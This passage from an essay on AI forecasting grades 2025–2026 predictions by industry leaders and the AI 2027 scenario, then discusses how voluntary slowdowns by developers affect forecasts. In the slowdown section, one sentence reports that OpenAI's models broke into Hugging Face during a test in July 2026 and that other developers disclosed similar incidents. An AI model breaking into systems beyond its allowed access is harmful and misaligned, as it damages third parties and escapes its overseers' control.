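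Some economic forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

The company heads' dated claims look worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades what it considers the loudest predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five. It counted one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked four as wrong:

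- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year.

Five predictions picked for their loudness are not a fair sample. Amodei's missed prediction also fits Todd's account quite well. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but by Anthropic's own count Claude's share of approved code was a little over 80% in May and passed 90% only by November. Amodei was therefore about a year late at his own company, and later still for everyone else. Todd suggests that when company leaders say six months, people should expect six to 18 months. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI would do most software engineering from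 start to finish within six to 12 months. That prediction may need the same adjustment, since in October OpenAI's agents still completed only about a third of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

Hinton made a different kind of mistake when he predicted the end of an occupation from AI's progress at one of its tasks. AI has become very good at reading scans, but radiologists also do a lot of other work, and hospitals still employ them.

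In February 2026, the AI Futures authors estimated that events had moved at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. If the scenario's AGI was due at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, then at that pace it would take 48 months and arrive in the spring of 2029, the early end of their revised range. Todd says that their later update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, which would put AGI between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. Reality was faster than the scenario in one respect, AI company earnings. The scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

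That is an impressive record for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. But stretching its timeline is only safe for the part that has already happened, which mostly involved better agents and more spending. The later part depends on AI research speeding itself up, and the grades for 2025 and 2026 are little evidence of whether that will happen as fast as the scenario described. The year in the title was also the authors' single most likely year, and their median was later.

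The scores are good evidence that forecasters have been too slow to believe measurable trends. They are much weaker evidence about the date of AGI, because that depends on the last missing ability. Suppose an expert predicts AGI in 2050 because she expects today's tests and tools to take ten years to mature, and then another 14 years before someone discovers how machines can learn on the job. If the measurable part goes three times as fast as she expected, it takes a little over three years and her date moves to about 2043. She has no reason to cut the 14 years as well, unless the faster tools also help someone make the discovery.

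Changes in forecasts show how researchers changed their minds and have no fixed connection with the technology, so extrapolating them is unreliable. The expected wait in AI Impacts' surveys, for example, fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 2030. A researcher who is confident that she will give an earlier date next year should give it now. She can't be sure that her date will move earlier, though, since in February the AI Futures forecast moved later.

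Forecasts will be easier to grade if forecasters write down what they mean. Lee describes the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who grades his own predictions from the year before. Of last year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The final prediction on his list for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Some people say AGI already exists, so he will probably be able to claim success next autumn whatever happens.

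### If developers slow down on purpose

All these dates also depend on whether people let the work continue. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that Altman told his staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's development. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development across the industry and for outside evaluators to examine the models. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg analyst, wrote that safety was becoming a more direct constraint on the leading models.

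The pauses have been short compared with the ranges in the table. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

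A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a date in the 2030s, but a lasting slowdown would. If all the remaining work went at half speed from the end of 2026, a date of 2031 would become about 2036, and 2050 would become about 2074. In practice, a limit on large training runs would push back dates based on scaling more than dates that depend on a missing idea, because researchers could still test new learning rules on small networks.

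A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown without knowing whether it will happen. Suppose she thinks AGI by 2031 is 50% likely if nobody slows development and 10% likely if governments or companies do, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A colleague who agrees with her about the technology but ignores politics will say 50%.

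AI Impacts removes part of this effect through its wording. Its respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and they date a specific task to when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. So a company that knows how to build a system but holds it back still counts. A ban on the research itself would still delay the date, because nobody would learn how to build the system.

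The same distinction explains how Amodei can say that AGI may come by 2027 and also ask the industry to slow down. He is estimating what developers can do while asking them to do it later. If they agree, his date will turn out wrong even if he judged the technology correctly. He also has two reasons to give early dates, since he wants a slowdown and is raising money.

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents in October 2026 wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping in what may be the same survey. Opinion has probably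 shifted towards caution, but the questions and samples differ too much to measure the shift.

Even a majority of researchers can't change the date of the first general AI just by wanting to. If the leading company halves its speed and a rival six months behind doesn't slow down, the delay is at most six months, because the rival can get there first.
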